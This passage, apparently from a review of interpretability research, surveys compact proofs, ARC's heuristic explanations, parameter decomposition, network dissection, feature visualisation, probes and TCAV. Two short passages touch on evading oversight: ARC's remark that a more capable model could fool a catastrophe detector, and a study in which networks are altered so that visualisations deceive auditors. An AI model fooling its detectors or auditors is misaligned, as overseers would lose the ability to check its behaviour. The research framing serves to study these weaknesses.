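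The second proof takes about four million times less computation than the first, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. The third takes 16 times less computation than the second, but its guarantee is a further 25 points lower. Shorter proofs needed more understanding of the network, which the study measures by how few numbers one would still have to look up in the network after accepting the explanation. That count is about a billion for the first proof, 16,000 for the second and 8,000 for the third. Gross and colleagues could not shorten the copying step, and they did not fully understand how the weights carry it out.

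A proof's guarantee depended on how accurately the proof described the network, as well as on the proof's length. Some proofs treat the attention scores as if they depended only on the size of the number attended to. This simplification was more accurate for some of the 151 networks than for others, and the more accurate it was, the higher the guarantee from a proof of the same length.

The main obstacle was small errors that follow no known pattern. The attention scores come from multiplying several weight matrices together. When Gross and colleagues simplified each matrix separately, every simplification left a small error. The actual combined error was also small, but the worst possible one was orders of magnitude larger, which made the guarantee worthless. For example, if 100 unrelated errors are each +0.01 or −0.01, their sum is typically about 0.1, but it could be as large as 1. A proof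 has to allow for 1 unless it includes an argument that the errors partly cancel, and there may often be no short argument for that.

### Explanations that nobody has to read

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the theory of AI safety, supported the work on compact proofs but doubts that strict proofs can ever cover a large network. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* explains that a proof must bound every accidental interaction between parts, including those unrelated to the behaviour in question. ARC would instead assume that parts are unrelated until someone points out a connection. Mathematicians reason this way about the digits of π. Nobody has proved how often 0 occurs among them, but one in ten is the sensible estimate. On the networks that pick the largest number, this approach gave estimates much closer to the real accuracy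 than the proofs did. However, these estimates are not guaranteed, since a connection that nobody noticed can overturn them.

ARC also gives up the requirement that people understand the explanation. In ARC's *Competing with sampling*, an explanation is a text in a formal language that could be as large and incomprehensible as the network. An algorithm takes this text as input and estimates a quantity people care about, such as the probability that the model does something catastrophic.

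The safety argument for such explanations concerns rare failures. Suppose a catastrophe happens only if three independent conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. Its probability is then 10⁻¹⁸, and random testing would need around 10¹⁸ runs to see it once. If the explanation shows that there are three conditions and that they are independent, about three million runs are enough to estimate their probabilities, which can be multiplied to get the probability of the catastrophe. This shortcut works only if the conditions really are independent. People don't have to follow the explanation, but someone must define "catastrophic", and ARC acknowledges that an automatic detector of catastrophes could be fooled by a model more capable than the detector.

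*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) makes progress on networks with random weights. Its algorithms estimate a network's average output from its weights, without running it on any examples. In networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, they outperformed random sampling, and their advantage grew when estimating the probability of rarer events. But random weights contain no learned algorithm, so explaining what training adds is a separate task. ARC does not yet fully understand "a single non-trivial problem of this type".

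ARC's results on trained networks cover only very small models. Its *AlgZoo* collection contains models with between 8 and 1,408 weights, trained on simple tasks such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. For a model with 10 weights and a list of two numbers, researchers could predict from the weights that it would fail about once in 13,000 tries, very close to the measured rate. The largest model that ARC more or less fully understands has 32 weights. Despite substantial effort, researchers have not reached that level of understanding for a model with 432 weights. They found several neurons in it that keep track of the largest numbers so far, but most of the others have dense connections that they could not work out.

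ARC's standard is stricter than the usual one in this field. It counts the facts in an explanation that just happen to hold, adds whatever remains surprising about the model's performance, and expresses the total in bits. An explanation gives full understanding only if this total is no larger than the amount of selection that training applied to the weights. For the model with 10 weights, the total was around 40 bits. A correct explanation can therefore fall short by listing many separate facts where a general reason exists.

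In *Returning to ARC*, the organisation's executive director gives the programme about a 10 per cent chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete. He thinks good explanations of trained networks very likely exist, but puts the chance that finding them is feasible at less than even. A critic replying to *A Bird's Eye View of ARC's Research* would prefer a less ambitious version of the programme that improves and tests the assumptions researchers already make when they analyse models. ARC called the reply probably the best critique of its agenda so far.

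### Splitting the weights

Parameter decomposition aims at much larger networks and accepts a less complete account. Most methods divide up activations. This one divides up the weights, which do the computing. Consider a layer that turns the inputs *x* and *y* into the outputs 3*x* + *y* and *x* + 3*y*. One can write it as the sum of two simpler pieces:

- The first piece reads *x + y* and adds twice that amount to both outputs.
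- The second piece reads *x − y*, adds it to the first output and subtracts it from the second.

Together the two pieces reproduce the layer exactly. When *x* and *y* are equal, the second piece reads zero and can be deleted without changing the output. But a piece that reads only *x* and a piece that reads only *y* would add up to the same layer, so requiring the pieces to add up to the right weights doesn't determine the split. The method therefore also looks for a split in which each input needs as few pieces as possible. If *x* and *y* are always equal or opposite, the first split is better because each input needs only one piece.

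Two versions from 2025 worked mainly on toy models. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) applied a third to a whole language model with four layers and 67 million weights. The model uses about 10,000 of the resulting pieces, and processing a single token requires 205 of them on average.

The method also requires that the unneeded pieces can be removed in any combination, wholly or partly, without changing the output. Without this requirement, an analyst could invent a separate piece for every training example, built only to give the right output on that example, plus a last piece that makes the total correct. This set would reproduce every output using one piece at a time, but it would be a lookup table unrelated to how the model works. It fails the extra requirement because the pieces interfere with each other when several are present. During training,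 an automatic adversary searches for the most damaging combinations so that the method can learn to avoid such interference.

The decomposition only partly passes this test. With all the pieces, the model's loss was 2.72, against 2.71 for the original model. With only the pieces the method had marked as needed, the loss was 2.94, a level the original model had reached after 12 per cent of its training. A short adversarial search over combinations of the supposedly unneeded pieces changed the predictions moderately, with a KL divergence of 0.83. A search 16 times as long raised the divergence to 40, so some of these combinations destroy the output.

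The trade-off between length and fidelity reappears in single predictions. Bushnaq and colleagues found 14 pieces that were enough to predict the closing bracket after "< u , v" when everything else was absent, but the same 14 failed completely against the adversary. An account that held up for a closely related prediction, one word earlier, needed 162 pieces. Even these accounts show only how strongly one piece influences another, not the function that connects them, so nobody could calculate the model's output from the diagram alone.

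People still want to know what each piece is for, so the pieces are given English labels. Dividing the weights exactly doesn't prevent errors in these labels. For example, one piece had an automatically written label about mathematical formulas, but it sometimes responded slightly outside them.

Knowing a network's pieces makes precise changes possible. Bushnaq and colleagues picked a piece that responds to the first character of emoticons and rewrote what it adds to the residual stream, so that the model strongly favoured a surprised face. They chose this case because it looked easy, but ordinary fine-tuning with 947 examples achieved the same result with fewer side effects.

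Two papers from 2026 address the computing power required. Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026), in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, recover only the pieces that handle chosen inputs and leave the rest as one large remainder. They extracted the part of a four-layer model that handles CSS, a language for styling web pages, with about 7 per cent of the computing power of the full decomposition. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, applied their method to Qwen-3-8B, a model with about 8 billion weights. They tie each piece to features that it reads from or writes to the activations, which narrows down the possible ways to split the model but means that errors in the features can carry over to the pieces.

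### A curve in place of a list

An account can also become simpler when researchers find a better mathematical object. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial language model, decides when to start a new line in text with a fixed width. The model receives tokens and cannot see the page, so it has to count the characters in each line. In one test, lines could be at most 50 characters long and the current one had 42. The next word, "aluminum", needed ten more characters, including its space and full stop, so the model had to break the line.

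The researchers began with a learned dictionary of directions, or features. Ten of these features tracked the position in the line, counted in characters. Each was active over its own range, such as 35 to 55 characters, and two or three were active at a time. As the count grew, each feature strengthened and faded a little later than the one before, which suggested that they marked points along something continuous. When the researchers averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150, the averages lay along a twisting curve. Six dimensions captured 95 per cent of the variance in these averages.

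On this view, the model's count is a position on one curve, and the ten features are ten markers along it. Certain attention heads compute how much room is left by rotating the curve for the current count relative to a similar curve for the line's width, so that the two match when the count is a little below the width. One head cannot distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17, but several heads with different rotations can. Later in the model, the room left and the length of the next word are represented in almost perpendicular directions, and a flat boundary separates the cases where the word fits from those where it doesn't.

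Gurnee and colleagues tested the curve by replacing the model's count with the average for another count, changing only the six dimensions. This changed the model's decision about whether to start a new line. Deleting those dimensions seriously harmed performance only where the next token was a line break.

The list of features describes the same process, but as many small parts and interactions, which Gurnee and colleagues call a "complexity tax". Describing the curve directly reduces this complexity. The everyday phrase "the number of characters so far" also works reasonably well, because it correctly names what the curve records. But it suggests a simple tally, and a straight-line formula fitted to the activations predicts the count well, explaining 98.5 per cent of its variance. Neither the phrase nor the formula would lead anyone to the rotation, which is impossible with a one-dimensional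 tally.

This kind of account takes researchers a lot of time, and it suits quantities that people already know how to measure. Gurnee and colleagues first tried to find the mechanism without the dictionary and made little progress. They were looking for a mixture of the current position and the line width, but the model represents the two separately.

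## What is lost when units are labelled with image categories or pictures?

Researchers have exact accounts of only a few very small networks. For larger ones, they have more often kept the existing units and given each a familiar label. Image classifiers are well suited to measuring how much precision is lost this way, because people can outline a concept in a picture and compare the outline with where a unit responds.

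### Network dissection

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, automated this comparison. They studied convolutional networks, in which a unit applies the same weights at every position in a picture, so its output is a coarse map of numbers. Their picture collection, Broden, has labels for about 1,200 concepts, from colours and textures to objects and scenes, and most of these labels apply to individual pixels. The algorithm has five steps:

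1. Run every picture through the network and record the unit's map.
2. Find the threshold that the unit exceeds at only 0.5 per cent of all positions.
3. Enlarge each map to the size of its picture and mark the pixels above the threshold as active.
4. For each concept, compute the IoU of the active pixels and the concept's pixels (overlap divided by combined area) over the whole collection.
5. Give the unit the label with the highest IoU, provided that it exceeds 0.04.

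Suppose the pictures contain a million pixels, so that the unit is active on 5,000 of them. Cars cover 10,000 pixels, of which 600 are active. Then

*IoU = 600 / (5,000 + 10,000 − 600) = 600 / 14,400 ≈ 0.042*

The unit gets the label "car", although 88 per cent of its active pixels are not part of a car and it is inactive on 94 per cent of the car pixels. The label still carries some information, since a unit that was active at random places would overlap with cars on only about 50 pixels. A concept can also pass when it covers only a small part of what the unit responds to. For example, a concept that covers 201 pixels, all of them active, passes with a score of 201/5,000, or 0.0402. However, a concept that covers more than an eighth of all pixels fails even when every active pixel lies inside it.

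Bau and colleagues used the pass mark to compare networks by how many different concepts their units matched, and other pass marks ranked the networks in the same order. The standard is weak only if "car" is read as an account of what one unit does. They also asked people to judge the labels for units that people had found interpretable in AlexNet, an early image classifier. In the last of its five convolutional layers, raters accepted 71 per cent of the automatic labels and 91 per cent of descriptions written by people. In the first layer, they accepted 37 and 82 per cent, because Broden has too few labels for the simple patterns that early units detect.

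### The network's own axes

Labelling units one by one makes sense only if single units are easier to interpret than mixtures of units. An earlier study found that random mixtures looked just as interpretable. To test this, Bau and colleagues replaced the 256 units in AlexNet's last convolutional layer with 256 random mixtures, by rotating the coordinate system, and ran the algorithm again. The number of different concepts with a matching unit fell by 80 per cent. Smaller rotations caused smaller losses. A longer version of the study, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), reports a significant drop in both networks it rotated.

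So training had lined up many familiar concepts with individual units, which supports labelling them. But a unit may not stand for just one concept, and another direction may match a given concept better.

The rotation does not change the network's outputs if the next layer first undoes it. Two networks can therefore compute the same function even though an analyst finds five times as many labels in one as in the other. An exact description of the function would fit both equally well, so the number of labels found depends partly on the coordinates in which the network stores its results.

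### Larger vocabularies

A label may fit poorly because the unit detects something with no single-word name. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, let labels combine Broden's concepts with AND, OR and NOT. One unit in a scene classifier detects sports fields in general, but network dissection had labelled it "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. A formula of ten concepts, which included tennis courts and baseball fields but excluded football fields, raised the IoU to 0.17.

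A single concept also counts as a formula, so allowing longer formulas could not lower a unit's best score. Across the layer's 512 units, the average best score rose from 0.059 with one concept to 0.099 with up to ten, and longer formulas added little. Even with up to ten concepts, a unit and its label overlapped, on average, on only about a tenth of the pixels that either covered. Mu and Andreas suggest that this may be because the activations are noisy and Broden lacks some concepts.

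They also inspected 128 of the units by hand and judged that 69 per cent detected a meaningful combination, while 31 per cent responded to at least some unrelated things. Some of the meaningful units had strange formulas, such as "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape". This one makes sense only if you look at the pictures and notice the vertical rails, for which Broden has no label.

A method that chooses labels from a fixed list cannot find a concept that is not on the list. It scores each entry and returns the best one, so a unit that responds to a missing concept gets the nearest substitute, or no label if the substitute scores below the threshold. The analyst cannot tell from either result that a concept was missing. Network dissection has the same problem with a concept that is on the list but appears in none of the pictures, because its overlap with every unit is zero.

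A poor search might also contribute to the mismatch, since there are too many formulas to try them all. Mu and Andreas kept only the ten best at each length and extended those. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) presents a method that is certain to find the best formula. In three networks, between 9 and 39 per cent of the labels from the usual search were not the best available. But in the affected units of one network, ResNet18, the average IoU rose only from 0.073 to 0.077, so better searching removes very little of the mismatch.

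La Rosa and Gilpin also found formulas with equal scores but different meanings. Both "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room" and "(flower AND NOT dining room) OR ball pit" fitted one unit. The formulas differ only for ball pits in dining rooms, and the collection has no such picture. A reader of the first formula would believe that the unit ignores ball pits in dining rooms, although nobody had tested this.

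All these scores cover only a unit's strongest responses. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) also computes the IoU for other ranges of activation, so one unit can have different labels for different ranges.

A label can fit a unit well even when the unit is bad at the task. Mu and Andreas also labelled units in a language model that judged whether one sentence contradicts another, using formulas about which words occur. The better a formula fitted a unit, the less accurate the model was when that unit was active (a correlation of −0.60, compared with +0.31 in the scene classifier). Many of these units had learned shortcuts. One made the model more likely to answer "contradiction" when "man" appeared in the first sentence but not in the second. Familiar words described such units well because the units were doing something too simple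 for the task.

### Labels from an open list

Broden's vocabulary is hard to extend because someone has to outline each new concept in many pictures. *CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) avoids this by using CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions. CLIP scores how well each word on a list fits each picture. The method then records how strongly a unit responds to the same pictures and labels the unit with the word whose scores follow those responses most closely. Any list of words will do, and the pictures need no labels. Labelling five layers of a classifier took four minutes, compared with more than four hours for network dissection.

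Oikarinen and Weng tested the labels on output units, whose correct names are known because each one stands for a class. They first used 267 units from a scene classifier. The names of these units were all on Broden's list, so the right word was always available. Network dissection gave the exact name to 44 per cent of the units and CLIP-Dissect to 58 per cent.

On an object classifier, CLIP-Dissect got 95 per cent of the names right when it chose from the 1,000 class names. When it chose from the 20,000 most common English words instead, the average similarity between its labels and the correct names fell from 0.97 to 0.53, where 1 means identical, because the longer list lacked many of the correct names, such as "sea lion". Its descriptions were a good match for 65.5 per cent of 500 randomly chosen neurons.

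CLIP-Dissect can sometimes label a unit with a concept that appears in none of the pictures. With a picture collection that contained no dogs or birds, it named the correct breed for 46 of 118 dog units and the correct species for 22 of 59 bird units. Two heron units got the right names from pictures that included dolphins and dinosaurs, because CLIP can score how much a dolphin looks like a heron. But the concept has to be on the list of candidate concepts, and CLIP has to recognise it, so the method may fail on specialised material such as astronomical images. CLIP-Dissect also ignores where in the picture a unit responds, which makes simple local patterns harder to identify.

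### Pictures instead of words

A picture can show vertical rails even if no one has a word for them. Researchers have used two kinds of picture to explain a unit. Natural examples are the photographs that activate the unit most. To make a feature visualisation, a program starts with noise and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to increase the unit's activation. Many researchers expected these synthetic images to isolate what the unit detects more precisely than photographs do, because they need not look like photographs.

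Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, tested how well pictures explain units by asking people to predict activations. Participants saw nine pictures that strongly activated a unit and nine that activated it very weakly, then chose which of two new photographs would activate it more. Guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time.

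| Pictures shown | Synthetic | Natural |
|---|---|---|
| Nine of each kind, 10 participants | 82% | 92% |
| Nine of each kind, 23 other participants | 72% | 91% |
| One strongly activating picture only | about 65% | 73% |

People also answered almost four seconds faster with natural examples, and experts did no better than lay people. Someone who knew the answer in 84 per cent of cases and guessed in the rest would score 92 per cent on average, and someone who knew it in 64 per cent of cases would score 82 per cent.

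These scores are close to an upper limit, because the two new photographs came from opposite extremes of the unit's range. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, repeated the experiment with 767 units from nine networks. They collected over 130,000 responses, of which 76,000 passed quality checks. Participants scored about 80 per cent with natural examples, which beat synthetic images in every network. Larger networks and larger training sets did not improve the scores.

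They then made the task slightly harder for two of the networks by choosing the new photographs from the top and bottom 1 per cent of activations instead of the most extreme ones. Scores with natural examples dropped sharply, and those with synthetic images fell almost to chance. The activations showed no sudden break to suggest that the unit was behaving differently in this range. People had learned to recognise a unit's most extreme responses, but had learned much less about its ordinary ones. Pictures avoid a fixed vocabulary, but viewers still have to work out which shared property matters and often get it wrong.

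In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) showed that someone with access to a network can alter it so that the synthetic images used to visualise its units have nothing to do with how it treats real photographs, while its accuracy hardly changes. This would deceive an auditor who relied on the images. They also tested ordinary networks. If a visualisation of a "cat" unit explains how the network recognises cats, it should activate much the same intermediate units as a photograph of a cat. Instead, the networks processed visualisations largely along different paths. The researchers also proved that no one can guarantee that visualisations are reliable without already knowing a lot about the network. They still consider the images useful for exploring it.

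*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) tries to keep synthetic images closer to real ones. It adjusts an image until its activations in several earlier layers have the same spread of values as those of real reference photographs, rather than looking for the image that activates a unit most. For units inside the network, it gives more weight to activations that contribute to the unit, so that grass behind an animal does not end up in the picture of an ear.

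VITAL's images are much easier to recognise than those from MACO, a leading earlier method. CLIP correctly named the class in 67 per cent of the images VITAL made for the classifier ResNet-50, compared with 13 per cent of MACO's and 69 per cent of real photographs. In a study with 58 people, VITAL's images also matched given words and reference photographs better, and people described them more accurately. But this is mostly evidence of plausibility. VITAL copies statistics from photographs of the class, so some resemblance is built in, and a recognisable image may not help anyone predict how a unit responds to less extreme inputs.

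### Will the label hold on new data?

A label might fit one collection of pictures by luck. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, derive limits on how far this can mislead. Machine learning searches for a network that matches human labels, while labelling searches for a concept that matches a unit. The two problems have the same form, so the standard mathematics for predicting how a trained model will do on new data can be adapted to labels. For IoU, with probability at least 1 − δ, the difference between a label's score on the sample and its true score is at most

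*√( ln(2C/δ) / (2m) )*

for every concept on the list. *C* is the number of concepts and *m* the number of pictures in which the unit is active or the concept is present. With 1,000 concepts, 5,000 such pictures for each and δ = 0.05, the limit is about 0.033. A measured IoU of 0.04 could then correspond to a true value anywhere between 0.007 and 0.073. A hundred times as many pictures would make the limit ten times smaller. The label with the highest measured score can fall short of the truly best one on the list by at most twice the limit.

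The guarantee assumes a finite list and pictures drawn independently from the same source as the new data. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are not independent, so the millions of pixels used in network dissection provide far less evidence than the same number of independent samples would. The guarantee also doesn't apply to other kinds of pictures.

Yan and colleagues also propose returning a set of labels instead of one. Their method draws 100 new samples from the original pictures, allowing repeats, and labels the unit afresh on each. It adds labels to the set, most frequent first, until they account for at least 95 of the 100 runs. In ResNet-50, the most common label from network dissection appeared in 79 per cent of the runs on average, compared with 67 per cent for CLIP-Dissect. Network dissection needed about two labels per unit to cover 90 per cent of the runs, and CLIP-Dissect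 needed three. In another network, ConvNeXt, network dissection needed seven, so a single label would have hidden a lot of uncertainty.

Yan and colleagues give a minimum probability that the set contains the right label, but it holds only if that label is on the list and scores higher than every other by a fixed margin. For the unit that detects vertical rails, the right label is not on the list, so the set could only contain substitutes. The calculation also treats the 100 runs as independent, although they all reuse the same pictures.

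A stable label can still be a poor one. If "bullring" has a true IoU of 0.05, a large enough sample guarantees only that the label will fit about as badly on new pictures. Yan and colleagues warn of a chest X-ray model with a unit that supposedly detects cloudy areas in the lungs but really responds to a particular hospital's markings. If the cloudy areas and the markings usually occur together, new samples from the same source will not reveal the error.

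## What does a probe for a human concept establish?

An analyst who labels units has to work with the units the network has. If she already has a concept in mind, such as "striped" or "deceptive", she can instead search the whole activation for a direction that tracks it. She usually does this by training a probe, a small classifier that predicts the concept from the network's activations. Training the probe leaves the network unchanged.

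### Reading a concept from an activation

A linear probe multiplies each number in the activation *h* by a weight, adds a constant *b* and converts the total into a probability *p* that the concept is present:

*z = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b*
*p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)*

Training on labelled examples adjusts the weights and the constant until *p* is close to 1 where the concept is present and close to 0 elsewhere. The weights give a direction for the concept. In the earlier example with four words, a probe for "singular" could have weights of 6 and −8 and a constant of −5. The activation for "cat" is (1.4, −0.2), so *z* is 8.4 + 1.6 − 5 = 5 and *p* is 0.993. The activation for "cats" is (0.8, 0.6), so *z* is 4.8 − 4.8 − 5 = −5 and *p* is 0.007.

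People draw three different conclusions from an accurate probe, and each needs its own evidence:

| Conclusion | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The activation contains the information | Accuracy on new inputs, compared with a suitable control |
| The network uses the information | A change in the output when someone changes or removes it |
| The direction matches its label | Accuracy on inputs where the concept appears without its usual companions |

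### Control tasks

If an activation preserves the whole input, a powerful enough probe with enough training data could learn any task from it. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, therefore measured how much a probe can learn by memorising. They probed ELMo, an early language model, for 45 part-of-speech tags. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag and used the same tag every time the word occurred. Knowledge of grammar doesn't help with this task, so the probe has to learn the words one by one. They defined selectivity as the probe's accuracy on parts of speech minus its accuracy on the control task.

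| Probe | Parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| With a hidden layer of 1,000 neurons | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| With a hidden layer of 10 neurons | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes did equally well on grammar, but the largest learned the random tags almost as well, so its accuracy is weak evidence about how ELMo represents grammar. On a harder task, finding which word each word in a sentence depends on, a large probe did slightly better on the random version (93.0 per cent) than on the real one (92.3 per cent).

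Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 per cent against 96.6), but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that accuracy may be higher on the first layer because the identity of each word is easier to access there.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) objects that a control task tests the probe alone only if the activations hold no information about the random tags. Activations usually do hold this information, because they encode word identity, which determines the tag. The paper's own method, which uses a prompt instead of a separate classifier, scored 74.5 per cent on random tags. It was the worst probe in the comparison by selectivity, but another test in the paper suggested the opposite. High control accuracy is therefore a reason to be cautious about a probe, but it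 doesn't prove that the probe's accuracy comes entirely from its own learning.

### Moving along a concept direction

A probe may perfectly read information that a network holds but that doesn't affect its output, like the first number in the two-number layer. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which probes detected properties that a model encoded but did not use for its task.

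Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, proposed a way to connect a concept to the network's output. Their method, TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors), works as follows for the concept "striped" and the class "zebra":

1. Collect pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures.
2. Train a linear classifier to separate their activations at one layer. The direction perpendicular to its boundary, pointing to the striped side, is the concept activation vector *v*.
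3. For each zebra picture, calculate how fast the zebra score rises when its activation moves a tiny step along *v*. This rate, *S*, is the gradient of the score multiplied by *v*.
4. Divide the number of zebra pictures with a positive *S* by the number of all zebra pictures. The result is the TCAV score.

Suppose a layer holds two numbers, *s* and *t*, and the zebra score is *s* × *t*. The gradient is then (*t*, *s*). If the concept vector is (0.8, −0.6), *S* equals 0.8*t* − 0.6*s*:

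| Activation (*s*, *t*) | Zebra score | *S* |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 2 | 1.0 |
| (2, 2) | 4 | 0.4 |
| (3, 2) | 6 | −0.2 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 0.2 |

Three of the four rates are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.75. The score counts pictures and ignores the size of the effect, so the rate of 0.2 counts as much as the rate of 1.0. A score of 0.75 therefore does not mean that stripes account for 75 per cent of the decision. The score also describes only tiny steps, and a larger step could have a different effect.

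Kim and colleagues tested TCAV where they roughly knew the right answer. They trained four networks to classify pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written in each picture, and varied how often the captions were wrong. To find out what each network relied on, they removed the captions and measured its accuracy. All four networks recognised cabs mainly from the image, while some relied on the caption for cucumbers. The TCAV scores closely followed this pattern. They also asked 50 people to judge whether the image or the caption mattered more, using saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect a prediction. These people were right 52 per cent of the time, when guessing would have given 50.

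The method exposed a mistake in a network that graded eye disease from photographs of the retina. The network gave weight to one type of aneurysm when it assigned the grade "mild", although doctors associate that sign with a more severe grade. The network did often grade mild cases as moderate.

### Removing the information

Another test of use is to delete the information and see whether the network's behaviour changes. Elazar and colleagues developed this idea under the name amnesic probing. In the simplest version, the analyst takes a concept direction *d* of length 1 and subtracts the part of the activation that lies along it:

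*h′ = h − (d · h) d*

The "singular" direction in the four-word example is (0.6, −0.8), and "cat" has a value of 1 along it. Subtracting this direction from the activation for "cat" gives (1.4, −0.2) − (0.6, −0.8) = (0.8, 0.6), which is the activation for "cats". If later layers use this information to choose a verb, the network should now give "sleep" a higher probability than "sleeps". If its output doesn't change, the network may not be using the information.

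An unchanged output is weak evidence, however, because the network may store the same fact twice. Suppose the layer had a third number that was 1 for singular words and 0 for others. Removing the direction above would leave this number intact, and later layers could use it instead. *Refit the Probe* (2026) states in its full title that ablating a single direction "is not a necessity test". One safeguard is to train a new probe on the altered activations and check that it can no longer find the concept.

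A changed output can also mislead, because removing a direction may damage other information. If the analyst took neuron 1 for the "singular" direction and set it to zero, "cats" would become (0, 0.6). Its value along the "noun" direction would fall from 1 to 0.36, and the network might then choose a wrong word because the noun information was weaker. Removing a random direction for comparison helps detect general damage. Madsen and colleagues consider amnesic probing an improvement on plain probing but hold that it still doesn't establish whether the network uses the information a probe finds.

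### What the examples have in common

Even a direction that the network demonstrably uses may have the wrong label. The analyst defines the concept by choosing examples, and the classifier looks for anything that separates them from the rest. A different set of striped pictures would give a different vector, and this can change the TCAV score a great deal. With the same four zebra pictures as before:

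| Concept vector | Values of *S* | TCAV score |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 2, 2, 2, 1 | 1.00 |
| (0.8, −0.6) | 1.0, 0.4, −0.2, 0.2 | 0.75 |
| (0.6, −0.8) | 0.4, −0.4, −1.2, −0.2 | 0.25 |

The network is the same in every row, but an analyst could report that stripes almost always help or usually hurt, depending on which examples she collected.

Kim and colleagues trained a vector on photographs labelled "CEO" and used it to sort pictures of stripes. The three pictures closest to the vector all showed pinstripes, probably because the CEO photographs contained suits and ties. Sorting pictures this way can help people notice such associations in their examples.

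Any random set of pictures produces some vector, so the method includes a check for meaningless ones. The analyst repeats the training, typically 500 times, with new random comparison pictures each time, and keeps the concept only if the scores differ consistently from 0.5. This check removed a result in which "dotted" had seemed important for zebras at one layer. But every run uses the same pictures of the concept. If they all show striped animals, every run can produce a vector that partly stands for "animal", and the check will not detect this. To detect it, the analyst needs pictures of striped shirts and of animals without stripes.

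### Concepts that preserve the prediction

Some methods avoid hand-picked examples by extracting concepts automatically. They collect the activations for many pictures of one class and look for a few components whose weighted sums approximate all of those activations. People then look at the pictures in which a component is strong and decide what it represents.

As with FVE, a small reconstruction error doesn't guarantee that the classifier will treat the rebuilt activation in the same way. Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues (2025), in *FACE*, started with pictures that a classifier had labelled correctly and replaced their activations with reconstructions from CRAFT, an earlier method. For pictures of trains, the classifier was then right only 40 per cent of the time. FACE adds the change in predictions to the quantity that training minimises:

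*½ × squared reconstruction error + λ × KL(original predictions, predictions from the reconstruction)*

The constant *λ* sets the weight given to the predictions. With this addition, accuracy stayed at 100 per cent for every class in the test. The KL divergence also limits how much the predictions can change. If it is 0.02, the absolute changes in the class probabilities add up to at most √(2 × 0.02) = 0.2.

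The extra term can change the explanation people read. For pictures of rabbits, CRAFT ranked the head as the most important concept, while FACE ranked the body fur first. Bhusal and colleagues point out that the head may seem more natural to people, but that the classifier need not rely on the features people would. Like FVE and loss recovered, the extra term does not test whether the names people give the components are accurate.

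### Forcing predictions through named concepts

A concept bottleneck model, a design Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020, is designed to make a network use human concepts to reach its answer. The network first estimates a list of named concepts and then calculates its answer from those estimates alone. A bird classifier might estimate whether the wings are red and the beak is long, and then choose a species from these two values. Training needs labels for the concepts as well as for the answers.

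The names can still be incomplete because of leakage, where a concept's value carries information that its name doesn't describe. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a "sports" concept that also encodes gender. Suppose a model gives texts about men's sport a value of 0.9 and texts about women's sport a value of 0.8. Both values mean "sports", but the next layer can compute 10 × (value − 0.85), which is 0.5 for men's sport and −0.5 for women's. Changing the value has exactly the effect that the weights predict, but the name "sports" leaves out the gender information the model is using. One remedy is to train the last step on the correct concept labels instead of the model's own estimates, so it doesn't learn to rely on such small differences.

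In August 2026, Madsen and colleagues applied the idea to a language model with 8 billion weights, Steerling-8B, which writes by filling in masked tokens. They used another language model to tag 6.6 million documents, merged the tags into more than 33,000 named concepts, and trained an annotator to mark these concepts throughout the training text. Just before the output layer, Steerling splits its internal state into three parts:

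*state = named concepts + unnamed concepts + remainder*

Each concept has a learned direction, which the model multiplies by the concept's strength. The model has about three times as many unnamed concepts as named ones, meant to capture what the named ones miss. At most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts are active at once. Because the output layer is linear, the score for every possible token is exactly the sum of the three parts' contributions.

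The sum would be exact whatever the concepts were, because the remainder is the state minus the two concept parts. Other measurements are needed to show that the concepts matter and that their names fit. After the second stage of training, the concepts, including the unnamed ones, accounted for 0.876 of the total size of the output scores. A language model compared each name and description with the tokens that the concept's direction favours, and rated the match 3.77 out of 5 on average. The sum covers only the last step, and Madsen and colleagues do not claim that people can understand how the earlier layers compute each concept's strength.

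Under their definition, an explanation is faithful if it correctly predicts, within a stated tolerance, how the output changes after an intervention, and if the intervention is of a kind the model was trained on. They treat the accuracy of the names and the share of the prediction that the concepts cover as separate requirements. Steerling shows why the training condition matters. After the first stage of training, the researchers tried to steer the model by adding concept directions to its state, but roughly a third of the less frequent concepts never became active, however strongly the directions were added. Training had not included such interventions, and steering improved after the researchers added them.

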